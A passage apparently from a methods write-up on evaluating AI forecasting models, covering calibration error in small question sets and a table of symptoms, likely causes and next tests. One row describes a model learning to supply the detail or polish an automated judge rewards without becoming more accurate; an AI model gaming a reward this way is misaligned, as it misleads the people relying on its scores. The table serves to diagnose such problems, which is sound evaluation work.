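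Small tests also exaggerate calibration error. With 265 questions in ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent would have an expected calibration error of about 0.06 by chance alone. Afifi and colleagues reported better calibration after training, but they measured it only on submitted forecasts. The untrained model skipped about a fifth of the questions, so the figures before and after training cover different sets of questions. Their Brier comparison avoids this problem by giving every missing forecast a score of 0.25.

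### From symptoms to the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores rise but forecast error does not fall | The judge rewards detail or polish, and the model has learned to supply it | Correlate scores with errors within each recent question, then repeat with the prose hidden |
| The judge's pick beats a random candidate but not the average | The scores contain too little information to justify picking one forecast | Reject the lowest-scoring candidates and average the rest |
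| Forecasts grow extreme | Training ranked candidates by single outcomes, or divided rewards by their standard deviation | Correct both models' confidence using earlier questions and compare discrimination, then retrain without the division |
| Gains vanish on later dates | Leakage in the older questions, knowledge that has gone out of date, or a judge fitted to one period | Repeat the older questions with saved evidence and a judge with an earlier cutoff, then test on open questions |
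| Swapping the reasoning text changes nothing | The forecast does not depend on the text, or the swapped texts were nearly alike | Swap in a plan with the opposite direction at forecast time, then change one claim at a time |
| The average improves but most datasets do not | A few series dominate the average | Report each dataset and the median, and repeat the test without the largest gain |
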